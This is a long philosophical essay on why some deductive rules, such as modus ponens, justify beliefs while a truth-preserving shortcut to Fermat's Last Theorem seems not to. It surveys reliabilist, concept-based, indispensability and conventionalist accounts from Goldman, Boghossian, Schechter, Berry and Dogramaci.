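The objection to Goldman does not require a valid rule. Suppose someone infers that x² + y² ≠ z² whenever she is told that x, y and z are positive integers. Her rule is invalid, since 3² + 4² = 5², but exceptions are rare. Of the million ordered triples of integers from 1 to 100, only 104 satisfy x² + y² = z², so if she applied the rule to random triples from this range, she would be right more than 99.98 per cent of the time. If she had no idea how rare the exceptions were, it would be odd to call her beliefs justified.

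Adler gives a similar example in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (2005). In a factory where exactly one widget in every thousand is defective, Smith plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK" without looking. Jones tests each widget carefully with a detector but makes a mistake three times in a thousand. Smith's method is more reliable, but Adler argues that only Jones can know that a particular widget is sound. Smith, who knows the defect rate, is entitled to be at most 99.9 per cent confident. Part of Adler's explanation is that Smith's method is certain to fail once in every thousand widgets, which is not true of the Fermat rule. But someone who follows the Fermat rule, like Smith, does not examine the particular case.

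The leap can look better than a proof if we judge by reliability alone. Suppose a careful reader works through a proof of 1,000 steps and has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each one right. If her errors are independent, she has about a 37 per cent chance of making none, whereas the Fermat rule never fails. Goldman admits in a note that his principles can justify a belief at the end of a long chain of processes that are reliable individually but very unreliable together. He replies that he is describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem.

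### Norman the clairvoyant

Boghossian connects the Fermat rule with a well-known family of objections to reliabilism. In Laurence BonJour's example, Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects. He has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Boghossian takes it as clear that Norman's belief is not justified.

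He chose this case because nothing Norman knows counts against his belief. Boghossian thinks that reliabilists have an adequate answer to cases where the believer does have contrary evidence. Goldman describes a man who goes on trusting his genuine childhood memories after his parents, whom he has every reason to believe, falsely tell him that he had amnesia. Goldman therefore adds to his theory the condition that a belief is unjustified if the thinker had another reliable process available, such as taking proper account of his evidence, that would have led him to give it up. Norman seems to have no evidence to take into account.

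Boghossian favours the diagnosis that Norman is irresponsible. Being justified is at least partly a matter of being blameless for what one believes, and a reliable process does not guarantee that. The thinker who makes a claim about fifth powers without doing anything to find out whether it is true seems irresponsible too. Boghossian rejects the view that a responsible thinker must be able to tell by reflection that she has good reasons, because that requirement leads to the Carrollian regress. He looks for something else that could make it blameless to follow modus ponens blindly.

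Reliabilists have several replies to Norman, and most of them work less well for the Fermat rule. Beddor discusses measuring reliability in the world of whoever is judging the belief, or in worlds where conditions are normal. Hunches about where politicians are tend to be unreliable in our world, so we may judge Norman unjustified even if they are reliable in his. But arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so the Fermat rule is perfectly reliable in all of them.

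Other reliabilists add a condition on the thinker. John Greco requires a reliable disposition to be stable and well integrated with the rest of the thinker's mind, and suggests that a disposition is less integrated if it produces few beliefs and they have little to do with her others. But the Fermat rule can produce as many conclusions as she likes, and they always agree with her calculations. Jack Lyons requires beliefs that do not rest on inference to come from a "primal system", roughly a specialised mental faculty that develops through learning and innate constraints. This requirement does not cover the Fermat rule, which is a rule of inference.

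Goldman replied in his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition* that Norman does have evidence against his belief. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed some sign of it by now. Beddor finds this reply attractive and tests it on a clairvoyant baby, who has not had time to notice any such sign. He is inclined to think the baby's clairvoyant beliefs are justified.

This reply explains much about ordinary people who leap to FLT. An adult who knows that mathematicians demand proofs, and that plausible conjectures sometimes turn out false, has reason to distrust her feeling that the theorem is obvious. But if she checks the Fermat rule on particular numbers, she finds the kind of confirmation that Norman lacks. Enough checks might justify her in trusting the rule, though her justification would then come from the checks. A child who followed the rule before learning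 anything about mathematicians would be in the same position as the clairvoyant baby. Anyone who shares Beddor's view of the baby should probably say that the child is justified too.

### Restricting the theory to simple inferences

A reliabilist could reply that reliability is sufficient for justification only when an inference is simple, which would cover modus ponens but not the leap to FLT. Boghossian had often heard this reply in conversation but could not find it in print. He answers with a dilemma. If a simple inference is one whose validity is easy to "take in", then the conclusion is justified by taking in that validity, not by reliability. If "simple" means something else, it is unclear why simplicity should matter to justification.

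Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, develops the reply in much the same way. He takes a simple inference to be one whose validity is easy to believe, and concludes that reliability is "parasitic" on ease of belief. But being easy to believe is different from being easy to take in. The thinker who finds the step to FLT obvious easily believes that it is valid, so a restriction to inferences whose validity is easy to believe would not exclude her. Taking in the validity of an inference seems to require more, and she may well not have done it. Boghossian, who doubts that anyone has explained how people can simply see that an inference is valid, would then owe an account of what she has failed to do.

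Defining simplicity by length does not help, because the Fermat rule fits on one line. Defining it by the number of steps needed to derive the rule makes simplicity depend on which rules are already available, and for someone who follows the Fermat rule that number is one.

A reliabilist can still resist the second half of the dilemma. People have a general ability to draw short deductive conclusions, which is fairly reliable, and a general tendency to guess at distant ones, which is not. An inference's simplicity might matter only because it indicates which of these produced the belief. The reliability of that process would still explain why the belief is justified.

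### Which process did she use?

The best reply to Boghossian's example is that reliabilists judge the psychological process behind the thinker's inference, whereas he judges the pattern it fits, which never fails. A single step from the axioms to FLT has no success rate, because it happens once and its conclusion is true. Only a type of process has one, because it can occur many times. If the thinker's process is leaping to unproved conclusions, it often fails, and her belief is unjustified.

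Goldman's treatment of Nelson already relies on this. If Nelson repeated exactly the same muddle, he would presumably reach the same mathematical truth again. His reasoning is unreliable only under a broader description, such as "confused reasoning", which also covers muddles that lead to false conclusions.

Epistemologists call the difficulty of saying which description is the right one the generality problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thinker leaps from the Peano axioms to 1,000 unproved arithmetical generalisations, and that 600 of them, including FLT, are true. One of the false ones is that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power, which is refuted by 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. This generalisation follows from a conjecture that Leonhard Euler made in the eighteenth century, and to an untrained eye it looks about as plausible as FLT. Suppose also that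 20 of her leaps concern sums of powers, 19 of them true, and that she makes 9,000 simple deductions from true premises without a mistake.

| Type of process | Inferences | True conclusions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaping from the axioms to FLT | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Leaping from the axioms to a claim about sums of powers | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Leaping from the axioms to any unproved generalisation | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
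| Drawing any deductive conclusion in one step | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96% |

Her inference to FLT belongs to all four types. If justification requires at least 90 per cent reliability, she is justified on three of them and unjustified on the other. A broader type is not always less reliable, because the broadest one mixes her leaps with thousands of good inferences. A reliabilist who picks a type just to get the desired answer has not explained why the inference is or isn't justified.

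Goldman saw the problem in 1979. He thought that people ordinarily have broad types of process in mind, and suggested that a relevant process must accept beliefs with any content as inputs. He wanted to exclude believing whatever the Pope says, a process that would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but would not seem to justify anyone's beliefs. His restriction also excludes the Fermat rule, which accepts only premises about positive integers, but allows modus ponens, which works on any subject. A reliabilist might hope to use this principled difference between the two rules.

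However, the restriction applies only to inputs, so it still allows the strange habit of concluding FLT from any belief, and this habit always leads to a true conclusion. It also excludes good reasoning about particular subjects. For example, someone who infers that a wall is coloured because it is red is using a rule about colours, but she still seems justified.

Beddor mentions two other approaches. One classifies processes as ordinary people do when they talk about beliefs. They would probably call the leap to FLT a guess or say that she was jumping to conclusions, and both are unreliable. The other includes in the description only what actually influenced the belief. If the same vague sense of plausibility produced all 1,000 of her generalisations, the fact that this one was about sums of powers may have made no difference. The relevant process would then be believing whatever generalisations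 seem plausible to her, which has a success rate of 60 per cent.

The causal approach gives sensible answers in other cases too. A thinker might have a feeling for numbers, like the one Hlobil attributes to Ramanujan, that leads her to 1,000 generalisations, 990 of them true. It is much less obvious that her beliefs are unjustified, even if she cannot say how she arrives at them. Goldman compares the way people see simple logical truths with the calculations of savants, who get answers through mental operations they cannot report.

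The generality problem may have no full solution. Baker-Hytch, in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argues that some beliefs resting on complex inferences to the best explanation have no process type that gives the right verdict. If so, no solution can succeed. But reliabilists are not alone in needing one, because most theories allow a person to support a belief by pointing out that she formed it reliably, and she too has to choose a description of how she formed it.

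### When the Fermat rule is a separate disposition

The causal approach works because the thinker's leap to FLT has the same source as her leaps to falsehoods. Schechter describes a case in which the leap to FLT has no such shared source. He imagines aliens who reason exactly as humans do, except that they also follow the Fermat rule as a basic rule. They do no rapid calculation and have no hidden proof. They are puzzled that Wiles went to so much trouble, because they can prove the theorem in four lines by supposing that x, y, z and n are positive integers with n greater than 2, applying the rule, and generalising.

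The narrow description seems correct for these aliens. Their beliefs about sums of powers come from a distinct and stable disposition that produces nothing else. They do not share Euler's mistake about fifth powers, because they have no general tendency to leap to plausible conclusions. As Schechter points out, their rule and modus ponens are both perfectly reliable, so reliability cannot explain why only following modus ponens is justified.

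A reliabilist might answer that the Fermat rule still belongs to a broad type, leaping across a large gap without a proof, and that most possible leaps of this type fail. But the aliens never make the other leaps, and the failures of other possible reasoners do not seem to count against them when nothing in their own psychology would produce those failures. The answer also works only if the reliabilist can say what makes a gap large, which the appeal to simplicity did not explain.

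Goldman's condition about available processes does not exclude the aliens either. They could check any application of the rule by calculation, but the result would always confirm their belief. No reliable process available to them would lead them to conclude that an inequality they had inferred was false.

Dispositions also have an important place in recent work on conditional reliability. Stewart (2026), in *Conditional reliability and induction*, considers an objection based on Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Call something "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined by then. All the emeralds examined so far are grue as well as green. But if people infer from this that all emeralds are grue, they will expect emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Since we can invent endless predicates like "grue", one could argue that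 inductive inferences are usually wrong even when their premises are true, and therefore that none of them can justify a belief. Stewart proposes a new analysis that includes inferential dispositions. This is a natural move, since nobody is in fact inclined to expect blue emeralds. But the aliens really are disposed to follow the Fermat rule, so an appeal to thinkers' actual dispositions would not by itself count against them.

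### How the thinker acquired the rule

In *Epistemology and Cognition*, Goldman distinguishes the basic processes of the mind from methods that people learn. A learned method justifies a belief only if the method is reliable and the person acquired it through a process that tends to supply reliable methods. His example is a woman who finds the correct algorithm for square roots among the papers of somebody she knows to be unreliable about mathematics, and adopts it anyway. Her answers are right, but she is not justified in believing them.

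A case from Goldman's 1979 paper shows why such a requirement is needed. Humperdink studies with a bogus logician, Elmer Fraud, who teaches him that any "or" statement with at least forty distinct parts is very probably true. Goldman assumes that the beliefs Humperdink forms by this rule are unjustified. Yet if the forty parts are unrelated and each is as likely to be true as false, the chance that the whole statement is false is less than one in a trillion. The problem is that Humperdink took the rule from Fraud, whom he had no reason to trust.

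The requirement handles the case of a student who adopts the Fermat rule on a hunch, because her hunches could just as easily have given her the rule that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power, which has counterexamples. It is much less help with Schechter's aliens, who may have been born with the Fermat rule. A reliabilist could require inborn rules to have a good origin too, but would then have to show that humans acquired modus ponens in a better way than the aliens acquired their rule.

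### Safety

Some philosophers approach reliability through knowledge instead of justification. They hold that a person knows something only if her belief is safe. In the version Beddor gives, a safe belief is one that is true in the most similar possible situations where she holds it by the same method. If a man knows by looking through his window that there is a dog outside, he could not easily have believed this falsely by the same method.

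Safety defined in this way does not rule out the leap. FLT is true in every possible situation, so nobody could believe it falsely, whatever method they used. Even a person who believed it because a coin landed heads would have a safe belief.

The natural repair is to require that the same method could not easily have led the thinker to a false belief. This excludes the thinker who relies on the coin, since it could have landed tails and led her to deny the theorem. It also excludes the thinker with 1,000 generalisations, who could easily have believed a false one and in fact believes 400 false ones. But the aliens still pass, because the Fermat rule cannot lead them from a true premise to a false conclusion. One might object that a slightly different history could have given them a worse rule. That counts against the safety of their belief only if following the worse rule would be using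 the same method, which raises the generality problem again.

### Accepting that the leap justifies

A reliabilist can also accept that the aliens are justified. She might say that people resist this because they cannot help picturing a human making a lucky guess. Goldman mentions a similar option for a world where a benevolent demon arranges for wishes to come true, which is to say that wishful thinking does justify beliefs there. Berry (2012), in *Default reasonableness and the mathoids*, tests other theories with creatures much like Schechter's, so defenders of those theories may have to accept unwelcome verdicts too.

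Goldman also suggests that people might judge such cases wrongly because they count a belief as justified when they think the process behind it is reliable, whether or not it is. This might explain the reaction to wishful thinking, which everyone believes to be unreliable, but it does not explain the reaction to the Fermat rule. Anyone who has heard of Wiles's proof can know that the rule never fails, and this does not make the aliens seem any more justified.

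Perhaps the aliens are justified but irresponsible, and people confuse justification with responsibility. Some reliabilists similarly say that a woman whose experiences are all produced by a deceiving demon has blameless but unjustified beliefs. Beddor objects that there is little independent evidence that people confuse justification with blamelessness, and the same objection applies here. Also, the aliens find their rule as obvious as human beings find modus ponens, and they have no evidence against it. If they are to blame for following it without a proof, it is not yet clear why human beings are not to blame for following modus ponens without one.

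A more modest view is that the aliens have some justification, but less than humans have for simple deductions. Schechter replies that this difference in degree would still need explaining. Goldman holds that beliefs are more justified when the processes behind them are more reliable, but the Fermat rule and modus ponens are both perfectly reliable. A reliabilist who thinks the two rules differ at all in the justification they provide must therefore explain the difference by something other than how often they lead to the truth.

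## What separates modus ponens from the Fermat rule

Schechter tells a story about aliens who follow the Fermat rule. They visit Earth and admire its tall buildings, physics and music. When shown Wiles's proof, they find its links between areas of mathematics interesting but cannot see what it adds to their own four-line proof. Only the line that applies the Fermat rule would trouble a human reader, since the others use ordinary logic.

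Schechter judges that humans rely on modus ponens responsibly and that the aliens rely on the Fermat rule irresponsibly, although both rules always preserve truth and each is basic and obvious to those who follow it. A good explanation of why these judgements differ has to identify a difference between the rules that matters to justification, but it does not have to persuade a sceptic about logic.

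The Fermat rule itself is at fault, not just the beliefs it produces. Someone who applies modus ponens to premises she has no right to believe makes one mistake, believing the premises, while an alien who applies the Fermat rule to an unjustified premise makes a second mistake by using the rule. A scientist who went straight from a mass of data to the correct theory, without working it out, would also be leaping too far.

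The aliens could make the same complaint about us. Suppose that instead of modus ponens they use a rule that Schechter calls MP-, which allows them to infer q from p, "if p then q" and the further premise that the Fermat rule is truth-preserving. They can easily establish the further premise. To them, a human who infers q from the first two premises alone has left out a premise.

### Explanations that also fit the aliens

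People may be unable to stop reasoning by modus ponens. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, nobody has a duty to give up a rule they cannot help following. Schechter thinks this makes justification far too easy to get. On this view, a man who could not stop inferring that strangers meant him harm would be justified every time. The aliens may also find the Fermat rule as hard to give up as we find modus ponens.

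Feelings of obviousness look more promising because they may work like perception. A person who opens her eyes seems entitled to believe that the lights are on because they look on to her. Perhaps a reasoner is likewise entitled to infer what seems obviously to follow. But Schechter doubts that such feelings accompany most everyday reasoning, and the aliens can have them too.

A reasoner with rational insight, in BonJour's sense, would be directly acquainted with the validity of her rule, rather than merely feeling that it is valid. But contact with something does not by itself justify beliefs about it. Everyone is in causal contact with elementary particles, yet most people know little about them. It is also unclear why humans could be acquainted with the validity of modus ponens if the aliens could not be acquainted with the validity of the Fermat rule.

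Berry considers a more detailed proposal that insight comes from mental images that share the structure of the mathematical objects they represent. Whether an image represents the numbers correctly may itself depend on FLT. Creatures born with such an image could use it to see that the theorem is true, but even someone who could look inside their heads would not find the image a convincing argument.

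On an evolutionary account, modus ponens belongs to a mental mechanism that evolved to serve an epistemic purpose, such as forming true beliefs. Schechter replies by imagining a civilisation of creatures physically like humans, whom lightning created from swamp gas a hundred years ago. They did not evolve, but they seem just as justified as humans in using modus ponens. And the aliens who use the Fermat rule might have evolved to do so.

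Gilbert Harman holds that people may keep the beliefs and methods they start with until a specific problem arises, usually a conflict in their overall view. On this view, the aliens could keep the Fermat rule forever, since it never conflicts with anything true. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson, Boghossian objects more generally that we cannot say when views conflict without already relying on some logic, so the appeal to conflict cannot explain which logical rules are justified.

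Logic itself might distinguish direct entailments from indirect ones, since modus ponens is a single step in many formal systems, while any proof of FLT from standard axioms is enormously long. In *Intuitions for inferences*, Dogramaci (2012) tests this idea on what he calls the easy/hard question: why can a person immediately infer some consequences of what she knows but not others? If she knows that all dolphins are mammals and that all mammals are born live, she can immediately infer that dolphins are born live. She may also know enough mathematics to work out whether most of the first ten digits of π are odd (seven are), but unless she remembers the digits, she has to calculate them first.

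The number of steps in a standard proof does not track this difference. In a typical textbook system the dolphin inference takes nine or ten steps, but nobody needs to draw nine intermediate conclusions to make it. The pigeonhole principle says that if there are more items than boxes, some box holds more than one item. It seems to follow immediately, but its proof from the axioms of set theory is fairly long. By contrast, it takes only a few steps to refute the principle that every property determines a set of exactly the things that have it. One asks whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself, but most people do not see the contradiction until someone points it out.

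Even if logicians found a better way to pick out the direct entailments, Schechter doubts that directness would matter to justification. Some laws of physics are more fundamental than others, but that does not entitle anyone to believe the fundamental ones without evidence.

It may be a brute fact, as Paul Horwich holds, that modus ponens is justified and the Fermat rule is not. Schechter finds it hard to believe that the many justified rules have nothing in common that the unjustified ones lack. If this were a brute fact, a defender of modus ponens would also have nothing reassuring to say about it, even to herself. The justified rules also seem to share a feature, since each involves only a small step.

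### Rules built into a concept

Anyone who understands the word "bachelor" seems entitled to believe that bachelors are unmarried, because that is part of what the word means. Perhaps modus ponens is part of the meaning of "if" too. A person who accepted p and "if p then q" but never saw any reason to accept q would not seem to mean what we mean by "if". But nobody needs the Fermat rule to understand addition or powers, since schoolchildren understood both before Wiles proved the theorem.

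Boghossian uses this idea to explain how a blind inference, one made without reflective grounds for trusting it, can still be blameless. Suppose a person cannot have thoughts of the form "if p then q" unless she is disposed to reason by modus ponens. Then she could not have checked the rule before adopting it, because she could not have understood the question. Since the check was impossible, it would be unfair to blame her for not making it.

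As it stands, this argument would justify too many inferences. During the First World War the French used "boche" as an insulting word for Germans. Michael Dummett suggested that two rules give the word its meaning: from "x is German" infer "x is a boche", and from "x is a boche" infer "x is cruel". People who used the word had genuine thoughts, but they were not entitled to conclude that any German they met was cruel. Schechter adds examples from failed science, such as phlogiston, a substance that burning objects were supposed to release. A chemist was not entitled to believe in phlogiston just because he had acquired the concept.

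Christopher Peacocke proposes that a genuine concept must have a meaning that makes its rules truth-preserving. No meaning would do this for "boche". But Boghossian invents a concept, "flurg", that meets the requirement. Its rules let one infer "x is flurg" from "x is an elliptic curve", and "x is modular" from "x is flurg". These rules preserve truth because mathematicians have extended Wiles's result to all elliptic curves of the relevant kind. Yet it would be absurd to claim that merely coining a word gives someone the right to believe such a deep theorem.

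Berry defines a concept, the "schnumbers", by stipulating that they satisfy the Peano axioms, that no proper initial segment of them does, and that Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT) holds for them. The first two conditions make the schnumbers a copy of the natural numbers, so the third implies that FLT holds for the natural numbers too. The concept is coherent because FLT is true. If everyone who has a coherent concept may accept the stipulations that define it, a reasoner can prove FLT in three sentences.

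Boghossian answers that flurg is a defective concept. A physicist can understand the word "neutrino" without believing that neutrinos exist. She only has to accept that if anything plays the role that the theory describes, neutrinos do. A thinker could hedge flurg in the same way, so that using it would not commit her to the theorem. She is irresponsible if she uses the unhedged concept when a hedged one is available. But nobody can hedge the concept "if", because hedging requires conditional thoughts. So people have to follow modus ponens without a hedge, and they are blameless for doing so.

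This account correctly separates the two rules. People can think about positive integers and their powers without following the Fermat rule, so the aliens can't justify following it in the same way.

However, Williamson denies that understanding "if" requires accepting modus ponens. His example, according to Schechter, is the logician Vann McGee, who has mastered the concept if anyone has but rejects modus ponens in its full generality. McGee's best-known counterexample concerns the 1980 American presidential election. Before the vote, Ronald Reagan was ahead in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind. People who knew the polls could reasonably believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it was not Reagan, it would be Anderson. But they could not reasonably conclude that if Reagan did not win, Anderson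 would, since Carter was much more likely to.

Boghossian could restrict the rule to exclude conclusions that are themselves conditionals. This would accommodate McGee, but Williamson's point is more general. An expert might be persuaded by a theory, even a mistaken one, to give up almost any rule for "if", and she would still understand the word.

Berry makes a different objection, that hedging leaves mathematics without support. On Boghossian's account, people are entitled to accept that numbers, if they exist, satisfy the Peano axioms. But when mathematicians use real numbers or elliptic curves to prove something about the integers, they conclude that it is true, not just that it is true if such things exist. Something other than the meaning of "if" must entitle them to that conclusion.

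In *Apriority*, Dogramaci objects that the account may show that a person is responsible in having a general competence with modus ponens without showing that she is responsible in making a particular inference. Someone who understands "if" perfectly may still slip and infer p from q and "if p then q", so understanding requires the general competence but not any particular use of it, even a correct one. Dogramaci compares this to a hunting licence that the authorities issue because there are too many animals. Overpopulation justifies some killings, but not those that happen after the herd has shrunk.

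### Harmless shortcuts

Perhaps some concepts justify their rules by being harmless. Adding a concept to a practice of reasoning is conservative if it allows no new inferences between statements that people could already express. "Boche" fails this test because it lets people infer "x is cruel" from "x is German", and they understood both statements before they had the word. Philosophers who follow Dummett call concepts that pass the test harmonious.

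Conservativeness may be too strict a requirement. The standard rules for "if", modus ponens and conditional proof, cannot alone prove Peirce's law, a logical truth: if (if (if p then q) then p), then p. Adding the classical rules for "not" makes it provable, although the law does not contain "not". Similarly, adding a truth predicate to PA and extending induction to cover it makes new arithmetical statements provable, including the consistency of PA. Schechter suggests that a defender could treat conservativeness as sufficient for a rule to be harmless, but not necessary.

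But the Fermat rule is conservative too. The aliens also have all the rules that humans used to prove FLT, so they could reach every conclusion of the Fermat rule without it. (Over first-order PA alone, the rule is conservative only if PA proves FLT.) If each of a thousand small steps is harmless, jumping from the start to the end is also harmless. The same would be true under any definition of harmlessness on which a series of harmless steps is itself harmless.

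### Rules that reasoners cannot do without

The argument about shortcuts does not work for importance. Even if every step on a long route is important, the shortcut may not be, because people who have the steps can do without it. Schechter therefore tries to distinguish the two rules by what reasoners need them for.

He and David Enoch proposed an account of this kind in "How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?" (2008), and Berry quotes its two main conditions. A thinker is justified in using a method as basic if there is a project rationally required of her that she can succeed in by using the method and cannot succeed in if the method is ineffective. Understanding and explaining the world is one of these required projects, because someone who never asked how anything around her worked would be failing as a rational being. Enoch and Schechter's main example of a justified method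 is inference to the best explanation, which means believing whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence.

Berry tests the proposal on imaginary creatures she calls mathoids. Scientists modify children in their first year at school so that the children find FLT and a selection of other theorems as obvious as 0 + 1 = 1. The children then live in their own colony, and nobody tells them about the modification. They can prove exactly the same results as we can, so their methods succeed in exactly the same situations as ours. If learning mathematics is part of a required project, their methods therefore meet the two conditions whenever ours do.

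She also argues that inference to the best explanation fails the second condition. In her example, everything more than five feet away from you is pea soup, which turns into ordinary objects as you approach. Inference to the best explanation would lead you to believe, wrongly, in distant houses and stars. Someone who started out convinced that everything beyond five feet was pea soup, but otherwise reasoned normally, would be right. So a person could successfully explain the world even where inference to the best explanation was ineffective. Inference to the best explanation would still predict nearby objects correctly in that world, but if that counted as success, the pea-soup method would also succeed in the actual world.

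Schechter's later account replaces the second condition. A package of rules is indispensable to a project if people can succeed in it by using the rules, and the package is minimal enough and not ad hoc. Thinkers are justified in using such a package for a rationally required project, whether or not they know it is indispensable. Rationally required projects include explaining and predicting events, planning, deciding what to do and evaluating one's own reasoning. Schechter does not know why these are required when making the best cheese soufflé is not. He thinks this may be a brute fact, but a much more believable one than a brute fact about modus ponens.

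A thinker must also succeed by using the rule itself, not because she is rewarded for using it. Suppose a tobacco company offers a scientist an enormous grant on condition that she infers that something is harmful from the fact that it is a tobacco product. The money would help her explain the world, but it would not justify the inference.

Schechter tests the account on three altered versions of modus ponens:

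| Rule | What it allows | Schechter's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| MP+ | From p and "if p then q", infer q and also that the Fermat rule is truth-preserving | Modus ponens does the same work with fewer commitments |
| MP- | From p, "if p then q" and the claim that the Fermat rule is truth-preserving, infer q | It is useful only alongside the Fermat rule, and the two together involve more commitments than modus ponens |
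| MP* | From p and "if p then q", infer q, unless q is about narwhals | The exception is ad hoc |

MP+ shows why usefulness is not enough, since it is at least as useful as modus ponens. MP- shows why we have to compare whole packages of rules, which also answers the aliens' complaint that humans have left out a premise. MP* is the most troublesome of the three because it is more minimal than modus ponens and nearly as useful. Only its arbitrariness counts against it, and Schechter admits that he still needs to explain what makes a rule ad hoc and why being ad hoc should make it irresponsible. He would presumably have to exclude the pea-soup method on the same grounds.

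Different packages can be equally good. For example, one can build classical logic from "and" and "not", or from "if" and "not". Schechter says a thinker may responsibly use any package that is minimal enough.

The mathoids now seem to fail, because they could drop the Fermat rule and still prove the theorem the long way. But people take shortcuts too, such as using the dolphin inference without deriving it in nine or ten steps. Berry points out that mathematicians treat both induction and the least number principle as obvious, although each is easy to derive from the other. The least number principle says that if any number has a property, there is a smallest number that has it. If minimality excluded every redundant rule, many ordinary inferences would be irresponsible. If it allows some redundancy, Schechter has to explain why people may skip ten steps but not the whole of Wiles's proof.

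Schechter could say that the difference depends on what the thinkers need. People would have little time left to explain anything if they had to derive every simple syllogism, but they manage well without the Fermat rule. Schechter accepts that whether a step is small depends partly on the agent and partly on the world. Some creatures might have to rule out equations between powers many times a day just to make sense of their surroundings, and have memories too poor for calculations or long proofs. In that case the Fermat rule might be indispensable to them, and using it would be a small step. For Schechter's aliens it is a large step, because they have human abilities and could do without the rule.

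On Schechter's account, two reasoners could follow the same rule, find it equally obvious and both lack a proof of it, yet only one would be responsible, because of facts about their needs that neither had considered. Schechter explicitly allows this, since he does not require thinkers to know that their rules are indispensable. But he set out to explain responsibility, and he objected to reliabilism on the grounds that a rule's reliability does not by itself make it responsible to use. A reliabilist could fairly ask why an unnoticed fact about a thinker's needs would make it so.

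### The mathoids and the doctoroids

Berry used the mathoids to examine a popular view of a priori knowledge, whose justification does not depend on experience. Any chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and on this view it stops at "default reasonable" beliefs, which people are entitled to hold without any justification. If 0 + 1 = 1 is such a belief, why couldn't FLT be one for the mathoids?

A mathematician who skips steps in a proof can usually fill them in when someone asks. The mathoids cannot fill in the steps between the Peano axioms and FLT. They would accept each step of Wiles's proof if they saw it, but they are no better than other people at finding the proof. This inability explains why they seem to lack knowledge. But by hypothesis nobody can supply such steps for a default reasonable belief, so we cannot use this explanation to determine which beliefs may go unsupported.

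One could accept that the mathoids know the theorem because their beliefs are reliable and coherent. Berry invents the doctoroids to show what this would involve. Engineers who want to avoid six years of medical training create people who find true claims about chemistry and medicine obvious. As soon as the doctoroids wonder what smoking does to people, they find it obvious that smoking causes cancer. Their beliefs are also reliable and coherent. If reliability and coherence are enough, one can know a priori that smoking causes cancer, which most philosophers would regard as a clear example of something people had to learn from experience.

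Stricter conditions tend to exclude humans along with the mathoids. If a thinker must be able to explain how she came to have reliable mathematical intuitions, hardly anyone knows that 0 + 1 = 1, since philosophers have no agreed explanation. If she only needs to be able to discover an explanation eventually, the mathoids could discover theirs too. Limiting default reasonable beliefs to those that every possible thinker must accept would exclude FLT, but it would also exclude induction and perhaps much of classical logic, since intuitionists are thinkers who reject the general principle that every statement is either true or false.

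Berry concludes that if a priori knowledge rests on default reasonable beliefs, nothing in the existing literature identifies a principled difference between the mathoids and us. She describes three ways to respond. Philosophers can look for another foundation for a priori knowledge, although appeals to coherence or rational insight meet similar difficulties. They can say that the difference is real but depends on human psychology, just as what is edible depends on what humans can digest. Or they can accept that the mathoids know FLT.

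Berry does not choose between these responses, but she suspects that the intuition against the mathoids is misleading. In an ordinary discussion, a good argument starts from premises the other person accepts and moves by steps they accept. She suggests that the idea of an argument that is good without qualification is an idealised version of this, with a normal human being as the other person. The mathoids would then seem ignorant only because their starting points are so far from ours.

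She did not direct her argument at Schechter's later version of indispensability, which does offer a difference, namely that the mathoids have an assumption they could do without. This difference is principled only if we can find standards for minimality and arbitrariness that do not simply reproduce human judgments about which steps are small.

### Rationality as coordination

Dogramaci gives separate answers to two questions: what a thinker can say in support of her own inferences, and why others call them rational. *Intuitions for inferences* concerns only the first. He notes that philosophers since Descartes have mostly said that a reasoner must recognise that her conclusion follows, and he develops an objection from Boghossian to this view. Someone who believes that Jordan was injured, and that if he was injured then Chicago lost, can infer that Chicago lost. Also recognising that if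 both premises are true, then Chicago lost would add nothing, because she already had a conditional that took her to the conclusion.

Dogramaci takes his alternative from David Hume, who thought that people who see a flame come to expect heat out of habit, without perceiving any connection between the two. Dogramaci appeals to conditional intuitions, in which a conclusion seems true given certain premises. For him, an intuition is a conscious temptation to believe something. On this view, different people can find different consequences easy, as Ramanujan and Hardy might, and the aliens can find the Fermat rule easy. Dogramaci can accept this because he says only that intuitions explain the justification a thinker can claim from her own point of view. He leaves open whether other people should call her rational.

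Dogramaci takes up that question in *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning* (2013). His example is a mathematician who infers Peirce's law from no premises, as a basic rule. The law is a logical truth, but few people find it obvious. The mathematician joins a team whose members want to prove as many interesting results as they can with little effort. When he announces the law, his colleagues cannot tell whether he has made a discovery or a mistake. They have to prove it by rules they all accept, and after that they no longer need his announcement.

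If everyone on the team follows the same rules, each member can safely rely on the others' testimony. Dogramaci thinks people encourage this by praising those who follow the shared rules as "rational" and criticising those who do not as "irrational". He calls this view epistemic communism. The shared rules must also be valid, since a team that coordinated on bad rules would make the same mistakes.

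This explains why people criticise the Fermat rule although it never fails. But Dogramaci concludes that nothing explains why modus ponens is rational and the Fermat rule is not. An explanation would need a property that all and only the rational rules have and that helps explain why they are rational. He argues that no such property exists if the rules are partly a matter of convention.

Enoch and Schechter wanted a feature that would show the justified methods "in a rationally positive light". Coordination does not provide one. If the rational rules have in common only that people have settled on them, they are united only in the way that the rules of the road are, and this does not show what is good about modus ponens apart from its being shared.

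Schechter counts Dogramaci among those who have to accept a brute fact, and Schechter's objections to brute facts apply here. Dogramaci has a partial answer to the objection that the rational rules seem to share the feature of taking small steps. He thinks people probably have an innate tendency to accept a common set of rules. Small steps may be the ones humans naturally take, which would explain why humans coordinate on them even if they are no better in any deeper sense.

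Dogramaci does not think this makes rationality relative to a community. A society that coordinated on different valid rules might have a word that sounded like "rational" and worked the same way, but it would apply to different rules. He says humans speak truly when they call modus ponens rational for everyone, including that society. So Schechter's aliens could truly call the Fermat rule "rational" in their language while humans truly called it irrational in theirs.

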